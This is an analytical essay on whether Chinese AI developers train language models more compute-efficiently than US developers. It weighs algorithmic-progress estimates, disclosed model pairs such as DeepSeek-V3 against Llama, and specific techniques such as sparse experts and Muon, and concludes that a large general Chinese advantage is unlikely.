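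Chinese models have trailed US ones by seven months on average. If efficiency rises by a factor of 4 a year, it rises by a factor of 4^(7/12), or 2.2, in seven months. If it rises by a factor of 20 a year, the seven-month factor is 5.7. A Chinese developer with methods no better than its US rivals' would therefore appear 2.2 to 5.7 times as efficient just because it reached the same capability seven months later.

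In the example, the measured ratio of 2.5 falls to 1.1 with the lower figure and 0.4 with the higher one. An analyst could report a clear Chinese advantage, no difference or a clear US advantage from the same two models.

Other estimates of g widen the range further. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several and offers a best guess of 10 times a year. For each capability level, Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The lines had a median slope of 16 times a year and a weighted average of about 60. The table also includes *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of pre-training from 2012 to 2023. Mertens and colleagues' estimate of 7.5 times covers the roughly 20 months between the middles of their first and last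 periods, which is equivalent to 3.4 times a year.

| Estimate | Annual saving | Worth of a seven-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.9 |
| Mertens and colleagues, all models | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, by Llama family | 4–20 | 2.2–5.7 |
| Epoch AI's best guess (80% range) | 10 (2–50) | 3.8 (1.5–9.8) |
| Scher's overall judgement (80% range) | 20 (2–200) | 5.7 (1.5–22) |

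Scher's method measures how quickly anyone can match an old capability with less compute. This rate is a poor choice for this correction, even though it seems to suit a country that is catching up, because some of the models that set the lowest compute for their level are Chinese, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. If Chinese developers are unusually efficient, their models make the line steeper, and dividing by its slope removes part of the advantage that the ratio should measure.

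The method is also sensitive to individual models. Its slopes for different capability levels range from 2× to 30,000× per year. A commenter on the post attributed this to Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for their ability. But when Scher excluded both, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell only to 44×.

Differences between developers can also look like progress over time. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and that GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. OpenAI probably had better methods than xAI. If the gap were a trend instead, the compute needed would fall fivefold every month, or about 240-million-fold a year.

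### Which benchmark the correction is for

The right value of g depends on what the score measures. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fitted a curve to the best scores at each level of compute instead of the average scores. It used the 98th percentile as the best score so that a few outliers wouldn't determine the curve. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve reaches 56 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 54 per cent on the hardest problems in the MATH test.

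They then checked whether a curve fitted to older models still described newer ones. From 2024 to March 2025, the MMLU-Pro curve hardly moved, but the mathematics curve kept rising. In the regression, the period effect for MMLU-Pro also barely changed, from 0.702 for October 2023 to June 2024 to 0.692 for the months after that, so all of the 7.5-fold gain came before mid-2024. The two results aren't independent, because both rely mostly on the same public leaderboard of open-weight models.

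For a Chinese model released in early 2025, a comparison on MMLU-Pro would therefore need almost no correction for a delay of a few months, while one on mathematics would need a large correction. Reasoning models have since raised mathematics scores much further, and neither analysis estimates g for these models. Epoch AI notes that none of the available estimates fully captures progress in post-training, because developers publish little about the compute it uses.

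### Compute is not assigned at random

A deeper problem with regressions like these is that the amount of compute depends partly on how good the methods are, because developers test their methods in small experiments before deciding how large a final run to pay for. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can bias the slope and the annual saving in either direction.

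If developers reserve their biggest runs for their best methods, the fit attributes gains from the methods to compute, making the slope too steep and the annual saving too small. If developers with good methods use smaller runs, the errors go the other way. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45 per cent a year, the estimate was 16.5 per cent when methods and data size had a moderate positive correlation, and 93 per cent when the correlation was moderate and negative.

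*Algorithmic progress in language models* may have a large error of this kind. Its data imply that extra training text helps far less than controlled experiments show, with an exponent of about 0.04 compared with 0.37. Whitfill roughly estimates that the study overstates the rate of progress ninefold. If so, an efficiency gain of 3 times a year would shrink to about 13 per cent a year, and a seven-month delay would hardly matter. Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The experimental figure comes from models trained with fixed methods. The Llama slopes do too, so Ho and colleagues' approach is less prone to this error, although it depends on very few models.

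One remedy is to find something that changes a developer's compute without changing its methods. The US chip controls limit how much compute Chinese developers can buy, but they also give those developers a strong reason to improve their methods, so comparing developers with and without the controls wouldn't isolate the effect of compute.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found in October that estimates of annual efficiency progress still differed by a factor of ten.

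### A ratio that changes with scale

A single efficiency ratio assumes that the developers' lines are parallel. If one developer's methods work better at large scale, the ratio depends on the capability level.

Suppose tenfold more compute adds 16.6 points for A's US developer, as before, but only 14 for B's Chinese developer. The US developer needs 2.5 times as much compute as the Chinese one to score 55, 1.7 times as much to score 70, and only 1.2 times as much to score 85. A ratio measured on mid-sized models would therefore overstate the Chinese developer's advantage at the frontier.

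Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found effects of this kind in experiments. They compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Most of the other improvements they tested, such as newer ways of encoding word order, gave about the same small saving at every scale.

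Two changes account for an estimated 88 per cent of the reconstructed efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both save more compute at larger scales. However, the experiments behind this estimate used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the estimate extrapolates to 10²³ FLOP, still well below the compute used to train any recent flagship model.

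Chinese and US developers all use transformers now, so the effect on a comparison between them is probably much smaller. But it could still matter because the largest Chinese runs with published figures used about 10²⁵ FLOP and the largest US ones used several times 10²⁶. A method that saves compute in DeepSeek's runs may save either more or less in OpenAI's.

The regression gives weak evidence that the slope changes with model size. The slope is 1.096 for the smaller half of the major developers' models and 0.467 for the larger half. A difference of 0.3 in log-odds corresponds to 1.9 times as much compute with the steeper slope and 4.4 times with the shallower one. Mertens and colleagues also tested for a change in the slope over time. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the change was well within the margin of error.

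### Small models trained for longer

For any amount of training compute, there is a best balance between model size and training text. A common rule of thumb for dense models is about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often train on far more text than that, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Their models then score lower than the same training compute would have allowed, so an efficiency ratio makes these developers look worse even though the choice may be a sensible business decision.

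A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the avoidable part of the prediction error falls with both parameters and tokens, each with the exponent of 0.37 mentioned above. If a model trains on r² times as many tokens per parameter as the best balance, then compared with a model at that balance, it needs this many times as much compute for the same error:

((r^0.37 + r^−0.37) / 2)^(1 / 0.185)

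Llama 3.1-405B was trained on 39 tokens per parameter, which uses about 4 per cent extra compute, while Qwen2.5-72B was trained on 250, which uses about 80 per cent extra. Comparing the two without correcting for this would understate the quality of Alibaba's methods by a factor of about 1.7.

The correction is much harder for a mixture-of-experts model. Its best balance of training tokens and parameters depends on how many inactive parameters it has, so the rule of thumb for dense models doesn't apply. DeepSeek-V4-Flash trained on about 2,500 tokens per active parameter, but without DeepSeek's experiments, outsiders can't tell how far that is from the best use of its training compute.

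### Single models and the choice of what to compare

Most public comparisons use one Chinese model and one US model. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.5 came out two months apart. After the correction for guessing, their MMLU-Pro scores in the paper's data are 73.2 per cent for V3 and 84.6 per cent for GPT-4.5, a gap of 0.70 in log-odds.

| Compute figures | GPT-4.5 compute / V3 compute | Ratio with slope 0.789 | Ratio with slope 0.467 |
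|---|---|---|---|
| From Mertens and colleagues | 63 | 8 | 2 |
| From *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | 115 | 15 | 4 |

The second row is more reliable because *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* counts only V3's active parameters and uses Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5. V3 is the more efficient model throughout, although the regression ranks OpenAI above DeepSeek. The regression estimates an average effect across each developer's models, whereas this comparison uses one model from each, and GPT-4.5 used an unusually large amount of compute for its score.

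Models from the same developer can differ greatly in compute efficiency. After allowing for compute, developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. On mathematics, the ratio was 186. Some of this spread must come from errors in the compute figures, and some from models specialised for other tasks.

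Taken at face value, the 41-fold spread means that comparing one model from each of two developers gives only weak evidence about which developer is more efficient. Suppose two developers were equally efficient on average and the spread followed a bell curve on a log scale. If an analyst picked one model at random from each, one model would be at least 4 times as efficient as the other about half the time.

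Analysts don't choose which models to compare at random. DeepSeek-V3 became famous because it performed well for its cost, whereas few people compare US models with less efficient Chinese ones. A Chinese model at the 90th percentile of this spread would look 6.4 times as efficient as a typical US model even if Chinese and US developers were equally good.

Companies also choose what to release, so the data omit the compute used for disappointing runs that were abandoned and for models kept for internal use. Chinese developers publish the weights and training details of many models of different sizes, including some unremarkable ones, while closed US developers enter the data mainly through their flagships. The Chinese average therefore includes more ordinary models than the US average, which would make Chinese developers look less efficient. Choosing the most striking Chinese model for a comparison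 makes them look more efficient.

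## What the comparisons find

Chinese and US models of the same kind are usually about equally efficient when both developers have published their compute. The large Chinese advantages claimed in public debate mostly come from comparing a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with a dense US model, or from guesses about a closed US model.

### Pairs in which both developers disclose

The ratio in this table is US training compute divided by Chinese training compute, before any adjustment for scores or dates. The scores are percentages from the developers' own reports and model cards, with the Chinese model's score first.

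| Chinese model | US model | Compute ratio | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B (Nov 2023) | Llama 2-70B (Jul 2023) | 1.0 | MMLU 71.3 and 69.0; MATH 18.7 and 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Sep 2024) | Llama 3.3-70B (Dec 2024) | 0.8 | MMLU-Pro 71.1 and 68.9; GPQA 49.0 and 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | Llama 3.1-405B (Jul 2024) | 11.5 | MMLU-Pro 75.9 and 73.3; GPQA 59.1 and 51.1 |
| Qwen3-235B base (Apr 2025) | Llama 4 Maverick base (Apr 2025) | 0.5 | MMLU-Pro 68.2 and 63.9; MATH 71.8 and 63.3 |
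| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Jul 2025) | gpt-oss-120b (Aug 2025) | 0.2–1.0 | AIME 92.3 and 92.5; GPQA 81.1 and 80.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (Feb 2026) | Nemotron 3 Super (Mar 2026) | 1.1 | AIME 86.3 and 90.2; GPQA 85.2 and 79.2 |

**2023.** DeepSeek 67B and Llama 2-70B are dense models of nearly the same size, each trained on 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's model scored 2 points higher on MMLU and slightly lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. If MMLU scores respond to compute roughly as MMLU-Pro scores do, the 2-point lead is equivalent to using about 1.5 times the compute. DeepSeek's model was released four months later. With general progress reducing the compute needed by 3 to 4 times a year, four months is equivalent to 1.4 to 1.6 times the compute, which accounts for all of this lead. DeepSeek's much larger lead in coding probably came from training on more code.

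**2024.** DeepSeek-V3 is the only Chinese model in the table with a clear advantage. It also scored higher than Llama 3.1-405B on MMLU-Pro, and Meta would have needed 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as it used to match that score. Including this difference raises the compute ratio to between 17 and 23.

Part of this reflects poor use of compute by Meta. In December 2024, Meta released Llama 3.3-70B, which scored within 5 points of the 405B model on MMLU-Pro with about a sixth of the training compute. V3 came out the same month, so comparing it with Llama 3.3-70B requires no correction for date. Llama 3.3-70B used 1.9 times as much training compute as V3 and scored 7 points lower. At the slopes Mertens and colleagues found, 7 points correspond to a factor of 2.9 to 6.1 in compute, so DeepSeek was about 6 to 12 times as efficient as Meta.

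The main difference in design is that V3 is a mixture of experts and the Llama 3 models are dense. In controlled experiments, using a mixture of experts reduces training compute by a factor of about 3 to 7, which leaves a factor of between 0.8 and 4 for everything else DeepSeek did differently. The comparison between Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3-70B supports the low end of that range. Both models are dense, and after adjusting for their MMLU-Pro scores the ratio is only 1.1 to 1.4.

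**2025.** Meta's disadvantage disappeared once it switched to a mixture of experts. In Alibaba's tests, its Qwen3 base model outscored Maverick's, but it had used 2.2 times as much compute. Adjusting for MMLU-Pro scores gives a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Meta also used a much larger model to help train Maverick, and counting any of that model's compute toward Maverick's would raise the ratio.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b matched Alibaba's reasoning model on competition mathematics and came within a point of it on GPQA. It used no more compute, and perhaps only a fifth as much. It did worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, scoring 14.9 per cent against 18.2. OpenAI may also have trained it on the outputs of its own stronger models, which the compute count would not include.

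**2026.** No leading US developer has published both the active parameters and the training tokens of a 2026 flagship. The best fully disclosed pair, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and MiniMax-M2.5, is much smaller. Nemotron 3 Super has 12 billion active parameters and trained on 25 trillion tokens, which is 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 6ND. MiniMax-M2.5 used almost the same amount by 6ND, or about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with attention and the other corrections. Nvidia's model did better on mathematics and MiniMax's did better on science. MiniMax also reported a much higher score on fixing real software, 80 per cent against 60, but the two companies ran that test with different tools.

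MiniMax allegedly trained its models on Claude's outputs, and Nvidia's documentation for Nemotron lists DeepSeek and Qwen models among the sources of its synthetic data.

Apart from V3, these pairs give no sign of a consistent Chinese advantage. However, Meta and Nvidia are not at the US frontier, and gpt-oss-120b was not OpenAI's best model, so the comparisons can't show how efficiently OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their flagships.

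### DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1

R1 and o1 were among the first reasoning models, and DeepSeek released R1 about six weeks after the full version of o1. Epoch AI's figures for the two models' training compute differ by a factor of 10.

On Epoch's index, o1 scores 142.3 and R1 139.3. At 2.8 points per doubling of compute, DeepSeek would have needed about 2.1 times as much compute to close the gap:

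10 / 2^(3.0/2.8) = 4.8

Six weeks of general progress would reduce this to about 4. The first developer to work out how to train reasoning models may also have used compute less carefully than one that already knew it was possible.

The estimate is only as reliable as the figure for o1. That figure ranges from 1.0 to 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which, combined with the different slopes for Llama models, gives a ratio from 0.9 to about 9. DeepSeek was probably more efficient, but this pair doesn't establish by how much.

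### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

We can do the same calculation for a 2026 pair by treating the US compute as unknown and solving for the value that would make the two developers equally efficient. Kimi K3 came out about 15 days after Claude Fable 5, so the difference in release dates hardly matters. K3 scores about 155.5 on Epoch's index and Fable 5 about 160.

A lead of 4.5 points corresponds to a factor of 3.0 in compute at the average slope, or 2.6 to 4.8 depending on which Llama family's slope is used. With K3 at 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Anthropic and Moonshot would be equally efficient if Fable 5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

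| Assumed compute for Fable 5 | Ratio before adjustment | Ratio at equal capability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 | 1.0 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 | 1.9 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 | 10 |

If Fable 5 is one of the 2026 Claude models that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, then on these central figures Moonshot was at most about twice as efficient as Anthropic, and possibly less efficient. If Fable 5 took more, the ratio could be much higher. The slope is also uncertain, because it comes from Llama models that had far less reinforcement learning than Fable 5 or Moonshot's model.

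### Azhar and Petrovic's four to seven times

In spring 2026, Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View joined a group that visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies. Their article, which appears in translation as Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), says that Chinese developers get 4 to 7 times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as the original scaling laws predict. (Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's performance to its training compute.)

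One estimate starts from national compute rather than training runs. It puts US deployable AI compute at three times China's in 2023 and nearly eight times by the start of 2026. By this estimate, China had roughly as much compute at the end of 2025 as the United States had two years earlier. On the further assumption that half of China's compute went to serving users, the compute left for training matched the US level of mid-2023.

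On that basis, Chinese models should have trailed by at least two years. DeepSeek and CAISI put the actual lag at three to eight months, and Azhar and Petrovic attribute the shorter lag to efficiency.

National compute is a risky proxy for the compute used to train a model, because it includes compute used for experiments and because far more companies share it in China than in the US. Here, though, it gives about the right date. The largest Chinese training run of late 2025 with a compute estimate is Qwen3-Max, at 0.9 to 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

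The bigger problem is that the baseline, a scaling-law prediction, assumes training efficiency stayed constant, so the factor of 4 to 7 includes improvements that US developers made too. Correcting only for an eight-month lag would leave a small advantage or none, with the factor falling to between 1.6 and 2.8 if methods improve fourfold a year, and to between 0.9 and 1.5 if they improve tenfold.

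### Epoch AI and the tenfold gap

In April 2026, Epoch AI concluded that a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute probably couldn't compete at the frontier. This tenfold gap refers to companies' total compute budgets, not the compute used for individual training runs.

Scarce compute gives a small developer reason to be efficient, and an untested method that fails wastes less money in a small training run than in a huge one. But larger developers can run more of the experiments that show which methods work at scale, and can pay more for researchers. Epoch reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. OpenAI and Google also developed several of the most important advances, including modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

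A company can do less research by copying others. Epoch's example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months. But even a company that knew exactly what to copy would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while its rivals kept improving. Followers also still seem to need experiments, since Denain and Wu found that MiniMax and Zhipu use most of their research compute outside final training runs.

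Epoch expects a several-fold saving from distillation, but doubts that such a company could close the whole gap even with that saving. It doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would close the gap, and it describes its evidence as limited.

This conclusion is compatible with an efficiency ratio above 1, because a Chinese developer could be three times as efficient as a US one and still fall behind with a tenth of the compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* goes further and argues that neither DeepSeek nor Kimi K2 is strong evidence of any Chinese efficiency advantage, since each country's advances soon reach the other.

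### SemiAnalysis and the release of Kimi K3

In July 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later, Moonshot released K3. According to The Decoder, Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind pointed to SemiAnalysis's statement and argued that a small lab with good judgement can reduce the compute needed for a frontier model.

SemiAnalysis made a claim about the amount of compute available and gave no efficiency ratio. K3 is not clear evidence against that claim. Moonshot says in the abstract of its technical report, on Hugging Face, that K3's overall performance trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and genaiassembling reports that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions for lack of compute.

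Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, responded to K3 by crediting Moonshot's team and its research on reinforcement learning, architecture and data with making up for much of the deficit. He added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. If Moonshot did so, it had more compute than its location suggests, and K3 would be weaker evidence of what a developer can do under the chip controls, although the efficiency ratio would stay the same.

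### The bank's estimate of training cost

*China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Penghui Li, 2026) reports an estimate from the bank UBS that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones. The estimate compares dollar costs, and the difference partly reflects cheaper electricity and better use of chips.

UBS also estimates that some Chinese mixture-of-experts models use up to about 10 per cent of their parameters for each token, compared with 15 to 30 per cent for some US models. The US models with published figures don't fit that pattern. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b each use about 4 per cent, about the same as Kimi K3.

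### Moonshot's 2.5 times

Moonshot claims a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency from K2 to K3, meaning that K2's design would need about 2.5 times as much training compute as K3's to reach the same prediction error. It bases this claim on scaling curves, which show how prediction error falls as training compute rises.

The scores allow a rough check. K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of K2, scores 145.1 on Epoch's index, so K3 is 10.4 points ahead. K3 probably took about 5.7 times as much compute as K2, which would add 7 points at the average slope. A further factor of 2.5 would add 3.7, for a total of 10.7, very close to the actual gap. But Moonshot also did a lot of reinforcement learning on K3, which could account for the last few points instead, so the claim is plausible but the scores can't confirm it.

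Even if Moonshot's figure of 2.5 times is exactly right, it only compares K3 with Moonshot's own K2, released a year earlier. Estimates of general progress range from about 3 to 20 times a year, but they often include gains from post-training, which Moonshot's figure leaves out. The figure therefore doesn't show that Moonshot is improving more slowly than other developers, but it isn't evidence that Moonshot is overtaking US developers either.

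### Savings from particular techniques

**Sparse experts** save the most compute. For its OLMoE model in 2024, the Allen Institute trained a dense model and a mixture of experts, each with 1.3 billion active parameters. The mixture of experts reached the dense model's performance with about a third of the compute. In 2025, the Chinese company Ant Group matched a 6.1-billion-parameter dense model with a mixture of experts that had 0.85 billion active parameters. Both were trained on the same number of tokens, so the mixture of experts used about a seventh of the compute.

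Increasing sparsity has diminishing returns. Most of the 1.69-fold compute saving in the *Kimi K2* experiments came from raising the total number of experts from 8 to 32 times the number active. Raising it to 48 times reduced compute by only a further factor of 1.15. A US developer that already uses sparse experts therefore loses little efficiency if its models are somewhat less sparse than Moonshot's.

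**Muon** replaces AdamW, the usual algorithm for adjusting parameters. Moonshot reported in February 2025 that Muon reached the same performance with about 52 per cent of the compute, a 1.9-fold saving. A Stanford group later tuned the competing algorithms more carefully and found a smaller saving, which fell from 1.4-fold at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. If the decline continues at larger sizes, Muon explains very little of any Chinese advantage.

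**Linear attention** reduced training compute by a factor of about 1.16 in tests of Kimi Linear, the small model in which Moonshot first tried the version K3 uses. Most of the benefit comes with long texts. K3 still needs full attention in a quarter of its layers to recall exact details from far back in a text, as codepointer explains.

Moonshot also lets each layer of K3 draw directly on the outputs of much earlier layers. In its smaller tests, this improved the model as much as training with about 1.25 times the compute. If this gain and the one from linear attention multiply, which may be only roughly true, together they give a factor of 1.45. Sparser experts, better data and other changes would then account for the remaining factor of about 1.7 in Moonshot's overall figure of 2.5.

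**Latent attention**, which DeepSeek introduced in V2, mainly saves memory. The model stores one compressed list of numbers for each token and expands it as needed. By codepointer's count, each latent attention layer in K3 stores 1,152 bytes per token instead of 49,152. This makes long answers much cheaper to generate, both in reinforcement learning and for customers, but it doesn't reduce the arithmetic of pre-training.

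**Eight-bit training** saves chip time and not operations, so it has no effect on a ratio measured in FLOP.

Some design choices make training slightly less efficient. Moonshot limited K2 to 64 attention heads to save compute on long texts, although doubling them would have reduced the prediction error by 0.5 to 1.2 per cent, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025).

If a US developer already uses sparse experts but has nothing equivalent to Muon, linear attention or the links between layers, multiplying the measured savings gives Moonshot an advantage of 1.6 to 2.8 times. A fivefold or tenfold advantage over such a developer would have to come mostly from something else, such as better training data, whose effect is much harder for outsiders to measure.

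### Why published techniques spread

Chinese developers publish these methods, often with the code, though Azhar and Petrovic name ByteDance as the main exception. Moonshot, Zhipu and Ant Group adopted latent attention after DeepSeek described it in May 2024, and Azhar and Petrovic say it spread in about a year. K3 uses DeepSeek's latent attention and an improved version of its method for balancing load across experts.

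US developers can read the same reports, and they wrote some of the research the reports build on. Google published large mixture-of-experts models in 2021. Keller Jordan, who introduced the Muon optimizer in 2024, later joined OpenAI. K3's linear attention extends Gated DeltaNet, a design by researchers at MIT and Nvidia. Nvidia also published the idea of giving experts a narrower input before Moonshot used it in K3.

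Publication mostly helps US developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic can adopt Moonshot's methods while keeping their own secret. A Chinese developer's lead from a published technique should last only until its rivals have tested it and started a new training run, probably a few months to a year. Skills that can't be learned from a report, such as choosing data well or keeping a large run stable, would give a longer lead.

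### The case for a Chinese advantage

DeepSeek-V3 is still the best single piece of evidence. It outperformed Meta's models of the same year and needed only a sixth to a twelfth of the compute for equal capability, and the figures for both companies are reliable. The comparison between R1 and o1 also favors DeepSeek. Meta could have used sparse experts in 2024 but didn't, so DeepSeek's choice to use them reflects a real difference in skill or priorities, even if Google had published the idea first.

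If the US lead in national compute grew from threefold to eightfold between 2023 and early 2026, that change alone should have added about 4 points, or three months, to the lag, but Epoch AI's index shows no clear increase. Chinese developers may have become more efficient relative to US ones, or US companies may have put most of the extra compute into experiments and serving users. Consistent with the second explanation, Epoch finds that the gap in training compute grew less than the gap in national compute.

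Distillation probably can't explain all of this. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone couldn't explain K3's results. Alberto, in *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet*, argues that scarcity made Moonshot inventive, and that a distilled model can hardly surpass its teacher, as K3 does on several benchmarks. The second argument is weakened by the fact that a developer can combine several teachers and then improve the student with reinforcement learning. Alberto also puts China's lag at zero, but the broader capability indices show a lag.

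### The case against

Chinese models trail US models by about five to eight months, which is about the lag that equal efficiency would produce if Chinese developers had a tenth of the compute. A developer with a tenth of the compute and the same methods is 3.3 doublings behind. At 2.0 to 3.3 points per doubling, that is a gap of 7 to 11 points, or about five to eight months at the frontier's recent pace. If the gap in training runs is close to the tenfold gap in company budgets, compute can account for the whole lag without a difference in efficiency.

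Disclosed pairs with similar designs are also close to even in compute efficiency in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The large ratios depend on US models that used a lot of compute for what they achieved. Epoch considers Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size, and Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-4.5 also used a lot of compute for their scores. Being more efficient than those models doesn't establish an advantage over the most efficient US developer.

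The two cases differ mainly in their estimates of how much compute the best US models use. If a model like Fable 5 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Moonshot would be about ten times as efficient as Anthropic, far more than the measured techniques can explain. If it used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Moonshot would have no advantage. McCandlish's statement suggests that most Claude models are in the lower part of that range, so I think a large general Chinese advantage is unlikely. It is still quite possible that Chinese developers are up to about two or three times as efficient as some leading US developers, or that US developers have a small advantage.
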